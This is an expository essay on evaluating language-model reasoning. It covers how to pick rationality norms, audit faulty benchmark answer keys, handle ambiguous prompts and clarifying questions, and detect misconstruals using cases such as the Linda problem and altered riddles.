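The sample was tiny and the choices were hypothetical, but a later experiment with 147 people and real money gave a similar result. The share who violated the axiom was about 41% both before and after they read the arguments, although 32 people stopped violating it and 33 started. Before reading, the violators were split about equally between Allais's choices and the opposite pair, which nobody defends. Afterward, 50 people made Allais's choices and only 11 made the opposite pair. Savage's argument persuaded 53% of the people who saw it and Allais's only 36%, but half of Savage's converts had started with the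 opposite pair, so they were easier to win over.

A different method gave Savage more support. The economists Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck asked people which general rules they wanted their choices to follow, and 83% picked the axiom. Three quarters of those people then violated it. When they saw the conflict, 34% changed their choices and 16% gave up the rule. People seem to like the axiom more as a general rule than when they see what it requires in Allais's case. Either reaction could count as the better-informed one, and the principle doesn't determine which. Hardman (2001), in *The understanding/acceptance principle*, finds little evidence that the principle can be used to choose between rival norms.

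Another version of the principle doesn't require explaining the norms to people. The psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West reasoned that more able people tend to understand problems better, so they should follow a correct norm more often. Results on most of the classic tasks supported the usual norms. For instance, students with higher scores on the SAT, an American college admission test, tended to do better on Wason's cards (a correlation of 0.39).

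On the cab and disease-test problems, by contrast, students who relied on the witness or the test result and ignored the base rate had higher ability scores than students who gave roughly the Bayesian answer. Explaining the Bayesian solution didn't move answers strongly toward it. Arithmetic alone doesn't explain these results. In another task, which required no calculation, students only had to pick out the facts a doctor would need to diagnose a disease. Those who picked the base rate scored no higher on the SAT than those who didn't, although those who picked how often healthy people have the symptom did score higher.

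In the cab problem, the reversed correlation fits the objection that the base rate came from the wrong reference class. A faulty norm is a much less plausible explanation in the disease problem, where the abler students gave answers above 90% and no serious rival to Bayes' rule yields such a number. Those students may have taken the 5% false positive rate to mean that 5% of positive results are wrong. The scoring probably contributed too, because Stanovich and West counted any answer below 10% as Bayesian, so a student who merely repeated the 5% or the one in 1,000 got credit. They suspected that many of the students scored as Bayesian weren't reasoning that way, because the same students relied least on statistics in other problems. A reversed correlation is a good reason to recheck a question and its answer key, but it can't show by itself that the norm is wrong.

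### Whether more capable models can arbitrate

Evaluators have capability scores for hundreds of models, so they could use the same method and check which answer the stronger models give. Before trusting it on a disputed norm, we should see how it performs on norms that hardly anyone disputes.

*Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (Richardson, Kearns and colleagues, 2025; published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026) provides such a case. The researchers used a theory of human reasoning to generate 383 logic problems on which the theory predicts people will commit a fallacy. One simple example concerns a card game. Either Mary has an ace and some other player has a king, or John has a queen and some other player has a jack. Sally has a king. Does it follow that Mary has an ace? It doesn't, because the half of the statement about John could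 be the true one, but in an earlier experiment about 60% of people thought it did. According to the theory, people dismiss the half about John too early because Sally's king matches the half about Mary.

Across 38 models, the average score was 40.6%, and correctness had no relation to capability (a correlation of 0.004). It is more sensible to conclude that capability failed to identify the right norm here than that logic has no special claim to be the norm for questions about what follows from what. The problems were a selection of cases that are hard for humanlike reasoners, and the measure of capability was Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by which answers users prefer. The models were also no newer than early 2025, and the reasoning models had only 2,400 tokens for thinking.

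The kind of mistake did change with capability. Among wrong answers, the share that matched the predicted human fallacy tended to be higher for stronger models, with a rank correlation of 0.36. The trend is modest, but it is a problem for anyone who treats agreement among strong models as a sign of truth, since the models might agree because they share a human fallacy. Richardson and colleagues mention the possibility that stronger models learn more from fallacious human reasoning in their training text.

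Their second experiment is more useful to an evaluator. They reversed the order of the premises, which makes no difference to what follows from them. This turned 65% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fallacies into correct answers and significantly affected most of the other models. A model following a respectable alternative to classical logic should not have changed its answers so easily.

The objection about training text applies equally when models give the textbook answer. The cab problem and its solution have been in textbooks for decades, so a model that answers 0.41 may be repeating its training text. Changing the numbers and the story can rule out a memorized answer but not a memorized method, and learning a method from textbooks is no evidence that the method is right. Some of this applies to people as well. Students with high test scores have probably had more statistics lessons, which makes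 it more notable that they departed from the textbook answer on the cab problem.

Models' opinions about Newcomb's problem may be weak evidence for which decision theory is correct. Oesterheld and colleagues found in 2024 that more capable models were more inclined to take one box, which seems to support evidential decision theory. But professional philosophers, who presumably understand the problem too, lean towards taking both. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL*, a post from August 2026, reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each named functional decision theory, which also recommends taking one box, as correct 100 times out of 100.

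The same post describes an experiment on how such opinions arise, in which the model Kimi K2.6 was trained on games against copies of itself. Two cooperating copies get 1 point each, two defecting copies get nothing, and a lone defector gets 2 while its partner loses 1. The training compared each answer with the others in its group. If a fraction $c$ of the group cooperates, a cooperator scores about $2c - 1$ and a defector about $2c$. Defectors therefore always score higher than cooperators in the same group, although a group of cooperators would score higher than a group of defectors. After this training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to say that causal decision theory is correct. On the DTBench attitude questions, 24 answers moved from the evidential side to the causal side and 2 moved the other way. The training included no arguments for causal theory. Kimi's opinion changed because a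 scoring rule favored one kind of behavior, so the opinion is no evidence about which theory is right.

Models may also understand one of the rival theories better than the other. A University of Latvia thesis, *Lielo valodas modeļu lēmumu teorētiskā uzvedība Ņūkomba tipa problēmās*, collected 5,760 model answers and found that about 84% of the expressed preferences were evidential. On questions with correct answers, the models got 93.8% right for evidential theory but only 48.7% for causal theory. Under the understanding/acceptance principle, a model's preference for a theory is weak evidence in its favor if that is the only theory the model understands.

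A better test would compare a model with itself, since this holds its initial training fixed. An evaluator could show it the arguments for both norms, in both orders, and see whether it settles on one. Giving the model more room to reason is a simpler variant, and Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026), in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, have tried that on causal judgments. They asked more than 20 models 11 kinds of question about two independent causes of one effect, and compared the answers with those of 48 students. The task gives no base rates or causal strengths, so no single probability is correct. Instead, they checked how well one causal model could account for all of an answerer's judgments:

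$$P(E \mid C_1, C_2) = 1 - (1-b)(1-m_1)^{C_1}(1-m_2)^{C_2}$$

Here $C_1$ and $C_2$ are 1 if a cause is present and 0 if not, $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the strengths of the causes, and $b$ is the chance that something unmentioned produces the effect. Step-by-step reasoning generally made a model's answers more consistent with one another. It had mixed effects on how much the models allowed for unmentioned causes, which is where they differed most from people. Most models assumed that little besides the stated causes could produce the effect, while the students thought other causes were more likely.

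Neither assumption is an error, but the choice between them affects which judgments look biased. When an effect has occurred, learning that one cause was present should make the other less likely. The students lowered their estimates by only about 0.1, which researchers usually regard as too little. But suppose that each cause is present half the time and has a strength of 0.5, and that unmentioned causes produce the effect 30% of the time. Then the correct drop is from 0.68 to 0.56, which is close to the students' drop. Their other departure is harder to excuse, because they let the presence of one cause affect their estimate of the other before they knew anything about the effect, although the instructions described the causes as independent.

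### How rationality benchmarks choose norms

A benchmark that produces a single rationality score has to settle all of these disputes, and it is easy to miss how it does so. In *STEER*, Raman, Lundy and colleagues (2024) were fairly careful about these choices. They listed 64 elements of economic rationality for which some notion of a right answer is well defined. Where the theory is ambiguous, their policy was to ask for the behavior they wanted, such as an equilibrium strategy. They also left the scoring rubric to the user, who might want a model to be as rational as possible or to reproduce human biases.

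Their sample questions show how much the wording matters. In one, the choice is between a job at \$82,500 and another at \$75,000 with a 50% chance of a \$20,000 bonus, and the stated goal is "to maximize your expected salary". The answer is the second job, at \$85,000, and nobody can object to the norm because the question specifies it. Another question is about what a company should do, given two drugs. Drug X has a 35% chance of saving 1,500 patients and a 65% chance of worsening the health of 500. Drug Y has a 50% chance of saving 1,000 and a 50% chance of worsening the health of 1,000. X is better on both averages, but someone who cares mainly about whether the drug works at all could maximize expected utility by choosing Y, and the question doesn't rule that out.

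*Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) builds more of the norms into its scores. It counts base-rate neglect and loss aversion against a model. It also uses questionnaires on attitudes to risk, although expected utility theory doesn't specify how much risk to take.

Zhou and colleagues' most questionable choice is their treatment of the prisoner's dilemma, the game on which Kimi's training was based. In the one-shot version, they measure rationality by how often a model defects, and the players are agents built from the same language model. Causal and evidential decision theorists disagree about whether to defect against a copy of yourself. A model that cooperates because it knows it is playing a copy would get a low mark for following evidential theory. In an endlessly repeated version of the game elsewhere in the benchmark,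 the score rewards efficient cooperation. Standard game theory supports both choices, but a user who sees only the overall score wouldn't know that it partly depends on a position on Newcomb's problem.

### One norm, several, or only consistency

An evaluator should score against a single norm if the instructions specify one, or if every norm with serious expert support gives the same answer. Examples include the disease-test problem, the cab problem once the tester has specified the accident rates, and Newcomb's problem with \$1,001 in the closed box and a 99% reliable predictor.

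If experts defend several norms that give different answers, the evaluator should score the output against each and report the results separately. The output is an error only if it fails all of them. DTBench's attitude questions allow for this, since an answer can agree with evidential decision theory, causal decision theory, both or neither. The same rule applies to Allais's choices, and a report on them should say "violates the independence axiom" rather than "irrational". The evaluator should include a norm because its defenders can state arguments for it, not because strong models follow it. Otherwise the evaluator would be grading the models against their own answers.

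Sometimes the right answer depends on beliefs or values that the task doesn't supply, and then only consistency can be scored. Helzner had this problem with a test in which models decided how to handle insurance claims. No answer key existed, and experts would have disagreed about what to put in one. Scoring by results would have been no better, because a good decision can turn out badly. He instead measured how closely a model's choices track expected utility, using a sensitivity parameter $\alpha$:

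$$P(\text{choose } i) = \frac{e^{\alpha\,EU_i}}{\sum_j e^{\alpha\,EU_j}}$$

With $\alpha = 0$ the choices are random. If two options are worth 0.6 and 0.5, the model picks the better one 73% of the time when $\alpha$ is 10 and more than 99% of the time when $\alpha$ is 50. The evaluator has to name the standard, because Helzner's number measures only conformity to expected utility. The number is also weak evidence of what the model believed or valued, because quite different combinations of beliefs and utilities fit the same choices about equally well. Coherent answers can still be wrong, so a consistency score should never replace a sound answer key.

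## Checking the prompt for ambiguity and unstated goals

An answer key can be wrong for the prompt as written even if it is right for the question the tester meant to ask. Evaluators should check for this before looking at any model's answer, because once they have seen an answer, it is easy to invent a reading that excuses it or overlook a valid one. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a July 2026 audit, software engineers judged each programming task from the problem statement, tests and reference solution before looking at models' attempts. Starting with the problem statement alone is probably better still, since people who know the expected solution tend to read the question to fit it.

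### Four faults behind the same wrong mark

Suppose a user wants a model to shorten a two-page sales report, and a tester marks the result wrong. The prompt may have been ambiguous, since "cut the section on costs" can mean deleting the section or shortening it. It may have left out information, such as the length the user wanted. The user may also have had an unstated goal. "Shorten this to half a page" is clear and complete, but perhaps the user needed the sales figures for a meeting and didn't think to say so. Or the prompt may have been fine and the answer key faulty, for instance because the tester's own summary left out a figure the prompt said to keep.

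*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared ambiguity with missing information by using six flawed versions of each of 48 tasks for AI agents. One task originally asked for the exact number of lines in a file. The ambiguous version asked for a suitable summary, and the version with missing information named the file without saying what to produce. Missing information reduced success more than ambiguity did, whether the flaw concerned the goal, the context or the restrictions on what the agent could do. A likely reason is that an ambiguous prompt leaves only a few readings to guess among.

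Unstated goals are harder to find, because the prompt looks complete. Abbaschian (2026), in *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection*, imagines a head of state who has an AI assistant write to the defense ministry. The head of state doesn't say whether the ministry should prepare for an action or carry it out, because this seems too obvious to mention. Rereading the prompt won't reveal such a gap, so it helps more to ask what the user will do with the answer and what they would be upset to find missing.

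An unstated goal doesn't always excuse the model. In the car wash question, the user doesn't mention that the car has to be at the car wash, but anyone who knows what a car wash is can work it out. A requirement belongs to the task norm if a careful reader could infer it from the prompt and its context. OpenAI draws a similar line for programming tasks, where studying the surrounding code can often resolve a reasonable ambiguity but can't supply a requirement that can't be inferred from the prompt. By this standard, leaving every figure out of a summary of a sales report is an error, but leaving out one minor figure that the user happened to need isn't.

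Benchmarks don't always score by this standard. Huang and colleagues held agents to all the original restrictions, including any that the altered prompt no longer mentioned. When the restrictions were unclear or absent, task completion fell by only 2.1 percentage points, but compliance with the restrictions fell by 73 points. The drop in compliance is a good measure of what users lose by leaving restrictions out, but it probably overstates how often the agents erred, because some had no way of knowing that a restriction existed.

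### Collecting admissible readings

A reading of a prompt is admissible if the wording and context support it well enough for a careful person to adopt it. To find these readings, an evaluator can give the prompt to several people who know the subject, without showing them the answer key or any model's answer. Each person works alone and writes down what the task asks for, any other admissible readings, and what else they would want to know. Readings that lead to the same answer can count as one.

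The writer of a question can't reliably judge how other people will read it. *DRInQ* (Arai and Ren, 2026) studied questions that imply more than they literally ask, as when a timid guest says "Don't you feel cold?" to a host sitting by an open window. GPT-4o wrote the contexts and the meaning each was supposed to convey. Annotators then chose among five possible meanings, and the researchers kept only items on which at least four out of five annotators agreed. Even then, in an ordinary sample, the annotators' choice matched the intended meaning only 81% of the time, so an answer key based on the intended meanings would have been wrong for about one in five of these items.

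Annotators who choose from a list can't report a reading that isn't on it, so it is better to let them write their own first. Five annotators may also be too few. If 20% of careful people adopt a reading, the chance that none of the five does is $0.8^5$, or about 33%. With 14 annotators, it falls below 5%.

When annotators disagree, they should see each other's reasons and answer again. Someone who overlooked a word will usually withdraw their reading. If they still disagree, the evaluator should treat both readings as admissible. A majority vote would hide the ambiguity, since a reading that two out of five careful people still defend is unlikely to be a simple mistake.

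The simplest remedy for an ambiguous question is to reword it. If rewording would spoil the question, the evaluator can write an answer key for each reading or make recognizing the ambiguity part of the task. Questions that nobody can repair should stay out of the main score. HLE-Verified, a revision of the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam, keeps uncertain items separate from verified and revised ones, according to *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026). A question with missing information may still be worth keeping. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) recommends changing the key for unanswerable medical questions to "not available", so that they test whether a model detects the missing information.

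Some disagreements are about strictness rather than meaning. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) used three AI models to look for mistakes in a test set's human labels. Gemini 3.1 Pro confirmed 191 errors, but at least two models agreed on only 118, and all three on only 38. The models differed mainly in how sure they had to be before calling a label wrong, so an auditor should report the count at each level of agreement.

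### What recent audits found

In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reported on a benchmark of 500 programming tasks. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that the model o3 hadn't consistently solved in 64 attempts. The engineers found material faults in 59.4% of these tasks. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required specific implementation details and so rejected many working solutions. We can't apply the 59.4% to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI picked tasks that o3 often failed. But the engineers found faults in about 82 tasks, so at least 16% of the 500 were faulty.

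OpenAI had recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July after auditing that benchmark too. An automated filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 tasks. AI agents then examined the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final judgment that 200 were broken (27.4% of the benchmark). A separate review, with five engineers per task, found 249 broken tasks (34.1%).

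Broken tasks can raise scores as well as lower them. The best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro had reached 80.3%, or about 587 tasks, but the engineers counted only 482 sound tasks, so at least 105 of the passes must have come from broken ones. Some tests were so lax that an incomplete solution could pass. An evaluator who rechecks only the answers marked wrong will miss such passes.

Problems written by experts can also contain errors. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems in FrontierMath, a very difficult mathematics benchmark. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. The corrected version followed in June, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the original 350.

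The fault is often in the instructions rather than the answer key. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) breaks down the changes that experts made to 17 questions in BIXBench, a test of biological data analysis. Of 24 separate issues, 21 were in the instructions. One question, for example, asked for an analysis of which biological pathways were affected but didn't specify which of two standard methods to use.

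Older multiple-choice tests seem to have lower error rates, though still high enough to matter when scores are close. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic-centered model, cites an estimate that 6.49% of questions in the widely used MMLU test contain errors. It also reports that wrong answers in the key limit the highest achievable score on ArabicMMLU to about 96%.

Reading every question takes a lot of work, so auditors use models' answers to decide which questions to check. Better models should match the answer key more often than weak models do, so the key is suspect when they match it less often. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, used this principle to flag questions in nine benchmarks, and experts confirmed faults in up to 84% of those flagged. Revising a benchmark can change model rankings substantially. In GSM8K, a set of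 school mathematics problems, earlier annotations marked 88 of 997 questions as invalid. DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from the bottom before the revision and second from the top after it.

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, developed a sharper version of this method with 114 models and seven benchmarks. They assume that a model of ability $\theta$ matches the key with probability

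$$P = c + (d - c)\,\sigma(a(\theta - b))$$

Here $b$ is the question's difficulty, $a$ is how sharply it separates weak from strong models, and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. The floor $c$ allows for guessing, and the ceiling $d$ is the probability that an extremely able model would match the key. They fitted the curve to each question twice, with $d = 1$ and with $d = 0$, and flagged the question if $d = 0$ fitted better. For one flagged question, the preferred answer in the key was that women are expected to take the lead in Japanese business meetings.

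Of the 874 flagged questions, 81% had a wrong key or no clear best answer, compared with 3% of the unflagged ones. But there were over 18,000 unflagged questions, so 3% would be about 550 faulty questions. The percentages also depend on GPT-5.4, which combined the judgments of several strong models to determine whether each key was wrong. If strong models share a mistake, as Richardson and colleagues' logic problems suggest they can, the method will flag a correct key and GPT-5.4's check will confirm the flag. A flag is therefore a reason for a person to look at the question.

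### When to ask and when to answer

Evaluators shouldn't repair every ambiguous prompt, because real users write them and models have to cope. We then need a norm for what a model should do. Suppose that the likeliest reading has probability $p$, that answering the wrong reading costs $L$, and that asking costs $c$ in time and annoyance. Answering has an expected cost of $(1-p)L$. If the user's reply would settle the matter, asking is better when

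$$(1 - p)L > c$$

Suppose 60% of annotators take "cut the section on costs" to mean shortening it, so $p = 0.6$, and the loss from asking is $c = 2$. If the report is about to go to a client, the loss from a misreading might be $L = 10$. The expected loss from answering is then 4, so the model should ask. If the report is a rough draft and the user can easily undo the change, $L$ might be 3, which lowers the expected loss from answering to 1.2, so the model should answer. The two options have the same expected loss when $L = 5$.

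This rule is a simple case of what decision theorists call the value of information. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) had models estimate how much a reply would improve their choice, and ask only if the gain exceeded the penalty for asking. A correct medical diagnosis was worth 10 and a correctly guessed animal was worth 1, so the same uncertainty justified more questions about a patient. The method did at least as well as the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions.

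Asking is less useful if the reply may not help. In *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026), 19 people worked with an AI planner. After the planner proposed a bad plan, 43% of their replies left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% for a standard simulated user. If a reply settles the matter with probability $r$, asking is better when $r(1-p)L > c$. For the client's report, asking and not asking are equally good when $r = 0.5$.

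A model can also make answering safer by stating its assumption, for example "I shortened the section and didn't delete it." If this lets the user catch a misreading and reduces $L$ from 10 to 3, the model should answer after all. *Right Numbers, Wrong Questions* (2026) provides a reference answer for each reading of an underspecified financial question and scores the basis that the model states.

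The table shows how to judge a response when the test allows clarifying questions. $L$ is the loss from answering without stating an assumption.

| Response | When asking is better | When answering is better |
|---|---|---|
| Asks which reading the user means | Correct | Error (needless question) |
| Asks something that doesn't separate the readings | Error | Error |
| Answers an admissible reading correctly, without comment | Error (should have asked) | Correct |
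| Answers a reading that isn't admissible | Error | Error |

When a model should have asked a question but didn't, its answer may be good on one reading of the prompt, and the error is the decision to answer without asking. The errors also differ in size. Failing to ask about the client's report raises the expected loss from 2 to 4, while asking needlessly about the rough draft raises it from 1.2 to 2. This applies only if the model can get a reply. Questions in *AM-Bench* received none, so an agent that rightly stopped to ask could still fail to complete the task, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge.

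Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, found that models asked a question in response to fewer than 11% of incomplete queries from real users, and larger models did no better. Their benchmark pairs 250 complete queries with two vaguer versions of each. For example, "Help me summarize this article into five bullet points", which came with a stated focus, becomes "Help me work on this article". A model should ask about the vague versions and answer the complete one, so the test also catches needless questions. The results don't show that every response without a question was an error, because Zhang and colleagues didn't consider how much harm a wrong guess would do. Someone who asks for a laptop recommendation without giving a budget loses little if the model suggests three at different prices.

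Telling models to ask more isn't enough. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that prompted models either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to recover what was missing. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) proposes that a model ask only when the reply would change the result, and Tang and colleagues' benchmark measures whether models do this. In one of its 43 planning tasks, a model plans rides for two vehicles. Vehicle 1's 10:00 return deadline changes the best plan, but Vehicle 2's 10:40 deadline doesn't, even though it sounds just as important.

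For each hidden fact $h$, a solver computes the regret, which is the loss that even the safest plan risks if the planner doesn't know whether the fact holds:

$$\Delta_h = \min_x \max\{\ell(x;\text{without } h),\ \ell(x;\text{with } h)\}$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss from plan $x$. The formula uses the worst case and needs no probabilities. If the regret is zero, one plan is best whether or not the fact is true, so there is no need to ask about it, however likely it is. Tang and colleagues found that four leading models were only slightly selective, uncovering 39–52% of the facts that mattered and 32–41% of similar facts that didn't.

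Sometimes the user can't settle the matter either. *The LALA Benchmark* (Foster, McGillivray and colleagues, October 2026) contains 236 questions on language and literature. In one, A has a lot of backstory to tell, B replies "Drop the lore man", and the model has to explain what B is implying. B may want to hear the backstory or may want A to leave it out, and full credit requires both readings. DeepSeek R1 chose the second reading, while Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the first after mentioning and dismissing the second.

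DeepSeek's answer looks like an error, but Gemini's is harder to judge. In slang, to drop something often means to release it, as in dropping an album, so most readers might agree with Gemini. The question's author decided which readings count, and only one person scored each answer, so we don't know how many readers would choose each reading. A good answer gives both readings equal weight if readers split evenly, but if they split 90 to 10, it should be enough to say which is more likely and mention the other. Foster and colleagues recommend that future ideal answers list the competing readings when the task is to recognize ambiguity. Independent annotators could add how common each reading is.

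### Whether such a test is impossible to fail

A reading is admissible only if something in the conversation supports it. If an evaluator credited every possible reading, almost any answer could count as right, and the evaluator might never find an error. Without a comma, "Drop the lore man" could also mean "get rid of someone called the lore man". Nothing in the conversation supports that reading, so an answer based on it is an error.

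Models sometimes misread what a speaker means. In one of Arai and Ren's examples, a younger sibling is struggling with heavy groceries, and an older sibling asks, "Do you need me to carry some of your shopping?" Annotators took this as an offer of help, but a model took it as a remark that the younger sibling couldn't cope. On 400 difficult items, most of the 12 models tested scored around 60%, while people averaged nearly 90%. A model's answer also has to be correct on the reading the model adopted. If it takes "cut" to mean "delete" and then deletes the wrong section, it has still made an error. It may take further tests to find out which reading a model adopted.

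The objection is stronger against readings that an evaluator adds after seeing the answers. If a model's answer suggests a reading that nobody listed, the evaluator can show that reading to new annotators, mixed in with implausible ones and without saying where it came from. If they accept it, the evaluator has to rescore every model, not just the one whose answer suggested it.

Counting more than one answer as correct also makes guessing easier. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a random guess succeeds 25% of the time with one correct option and 50% with two. A question with several acceptable readings may therefore reveal little about a model even if everyone agrees with the scoring, and rewording it is better than allowing another answer.

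## Testing how the model understood the task

Even with a list of admissible readings, an evaluator still has to find out which one a model adopted. An answerer's construal is its understanding of the task, and an unexpected construal can make a good answer look irrational. Psychologists have argued since the 1980s about how to detect unexpected construals, mostly over a puzzle about a fictional woman named Linda.

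### The Linda problem

Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, and as a student she cared deeply about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. Participants rank eight statements about her from most to least probable. One is that she is a bank teller, and another is that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement.

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, found that 85% of participants ranked "feminist bank teller" above "bank teller". This breaks the conjunction rule, which says that two things can't be more probable together than either is alone. With T for bank teller and F for feminist,

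$$P(T) = P(T \text{ and } F) + P(T \text{ and not } F) \geq P(T \text{ and } F)$$

Tversky and Kahneman's explanation was that people judge how well each statement fits the description of Linda, and that a feminist bank teller fits it better than a bank teller does.

Critics replied that participants, seeing both statements in one list, took "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist. People often leave such qualifications unsaid. In an example from *Failures of Contingent Thinking* (Piermont and Zuazo-Garin, 2026), someone who introduces two friends and adds that one is from Australia implies that the other isn't. Suppose Linda has a 5% chance of being a bank teller and, if she is one, an 80% chance of being a feminist. Then she has a 4% chance of being a bank teller who is a feminist and a 1% chance of being one who isn't, so on this reading the popular ranking is correct.

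Tversky and Kahneman tested the conversational reading by rewording the shorter statement to say that Linda was a bank teller "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement". Violations fell from 85% to 57%. The conversational reading may therefore account for about a third of the violations, but most participants still broke the rule when the wording excluded that reading. Even that share is uncertain, because the new phrase also reminds people that some bank tellers are feminists, which could correct a mistake in reasoning as well as a misreading.

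Another way to remove the rival reading is to show each person only one statement. The essay *Conjunction Fallacy* describes an experiment in which one group judged the probability of a suspension of diplomatic relations, and another group judged the probability of an invasion and a suspension together. The second group gave higher probabilities. The conversational defense can't explain this result, because the first group hadn't been told about an invasion and couldn't have taken their statement to mean "suspension but no invasion".

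Stanovich and West compared the SAT scores of students who broke the conjunction rule on the Linda problem with the scores of those who kept it. If the conversational reading is the more intelligent one, abler students should adopt it more often, by the same reasoning as the understanding/acceptance principle. The 121 students who broke the rule averaged 82 points lower than the 29 who kept it, a large difference by the usual standards. This counts against the claim that violators understand the question better than others. It doesn't show that all 121 reasoned badly, since students who do well on tests may be better at guessing what a tester means.

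When the problem asks how many people in a group are bank tellers and how many are feminist bank tellers, fewer people break the rule and the gap in ability largely disappears. Both sides can explain this, because counting people makes it easier to see that one group contains the other and leaves less room for the conversational reading.

### Using bets to identify a misreading

Participants may also have misread "and" as "or". People sometimes use the word this way, as when they say that the guests at a party are friends and colleagues, though few are both. Piermont and Zuazo-Garin show how bets can distinguish this reading from the conversational one. Their bets pay a fixed prize if any of the listed statements is true. If a person thinks one statement implies another, adding the first to a bet that already includes the second is worth nothing to them.

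| How the person reads the statements | Is it worth adding "teller and feminist" to a bet on "teller"? | Is it worth adding "teller" to a bet on "teller and feminist"? |
|---|---|---|
| As logic requires | No | Yes |
| "Teller" means a teller who isn't a feminist | Yes | Yes |
| "And" means "or" | Yes | No |

The bets can't distinguish the conversational reading from a mistake in logic, though. Someone who knows that "bank teller" covers every bank teller, but doesn't notice that this includes the feminist ones, would also answer yes to both questions. A more direct question is whether a bet on "bank teller" pays if Linda turns out to be a feminist bank teller. Anyone who says it does can't use the conversational reading to defend their ranking.

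But the question may make them see their mistake. Piermont and Zuazo-Garin treat this as a separate kind of learning, in which a person gets no new information about Linda but realizes that one statement implies another. The evaluator therefore has to ask people the question after they have done the ranking. A language model can be asked each question in a new conversation, so that no question affects the answers to the others.

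### When charity goes too far

We can invent a question that almost any answer would answer correctly. The social scientist Howard Margolis accepted that people usually give a reasonable answer to some question, but he pointed out that this question may have little to do with the words in front of them. In that case, the misreading is the mistake. A participant who thought the task was to rank the statements about Linda by length might do that perfectly, but the answer would still be wrong.

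The philosopher John Broome raised a more general problem in his 1991 book *Weighing Goods*. Maurice prefers staying home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying home. His preferences form a cycle, which standard decision theory counts as irrational. A defender can reply that staying home is really two different outcomes. If the alternative is mountaineering, staying home is cowardly, but if the alternative is Rome, it isn't. Write these outcomes as $H_M$ and $H_R$, with $R$ for Rome and $M$ for mountaineering. Maurice's preferences are now consistent:

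$$H_R \succ R \succ M \succ H_M$$

But this works for every cycle. We can label each outcome with the alternative that was on offer, so that Rome instead of home differs from Rome instead of mountaineering. The three comparisons then involve six different outcomes, none of which appears in more than one comparison, so no cycle can form whatever Maurice prefers. Filipović examines the objection that redescribing outcomes can leave the requirements of rationality empty in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*. Broome answers that we need standards for when two descriptions pick out outcomes that a person may reasonably treat differently. A person could arguably treat two evenings at home differently because one involves cowardice, but the order in which a travel agent listed the options would not justify doing so.

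*Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* instead defends the view that any coherent set of preferences is acceptable. On this view, decision theory assumes that the description of a problem already captures everything relevant to the person choosing. This view may be fair to Maurice, who is an authority on what he cares about, but it is less helpful with instructions, because a model isn't the authority on what somebody else's question means.

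*Constructive Decision Theory* (Blume, Easley and Halpern, 2018) discusses an experiment on choosing between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. 18% of people preferred radiation when the figures gave the number of patients who survived, and 44% did when equivalent figures gave the number who died. In the paper's formal model, someone whose choice depends on the wording is consistent, provided they don't recognize that "90 out of 100 live" and "10 out of 100 die" are equivalent. The model rules this out only if we add the equivalence as something the person knows. It is fair to expect anyone who can subtract to know it, so being consistent in the model doesn't excuse the different choices.

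Evaluators of language models already have a suitable standard for judging a model's interpretation of a task. The interpretation excuses an answer only if it is an admissible reading of the prompt.

### Famous puzzles with a changed detail

When researchers change a detail in a famous puzzle so that the answer becomes obvious, language models often seem to answer a different question. Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, wrote 30 matched pairs of original and altered riddles. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday. The solution is that Sunday is his horse's name. In the altered version, he rides out on Monday, which needs no trick to explain.

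Nine models answered each riddle ten times, and 100 people answered six riddles each. The models averaged 84.9% on the originals and 50.7% on the altered riddles, while people scored 50.5% and 80.5%. In 90.8% of their wrong answers to altered riddles, the models looked for a trick.

In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025), Malek, Ge and colleagues altered 97 well-known puzzles and called the results "unpuzzles". One original has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons on an island. Whenever two of different colors meet, both change to the third color. They can never all become the same color, though proving it takes some work. With 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, they obviously can, because the purple and yellow ones can pair off and all turn maroon.

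| Experiment | Who answered | Original puzzles | Altered puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fascendini and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| Fascendini and colleagues | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| Malek and colleagues | o3 | 87.6% | 74.2% |
| Malek and colleagues | GPT-4o | 75.3% | 19.6% |

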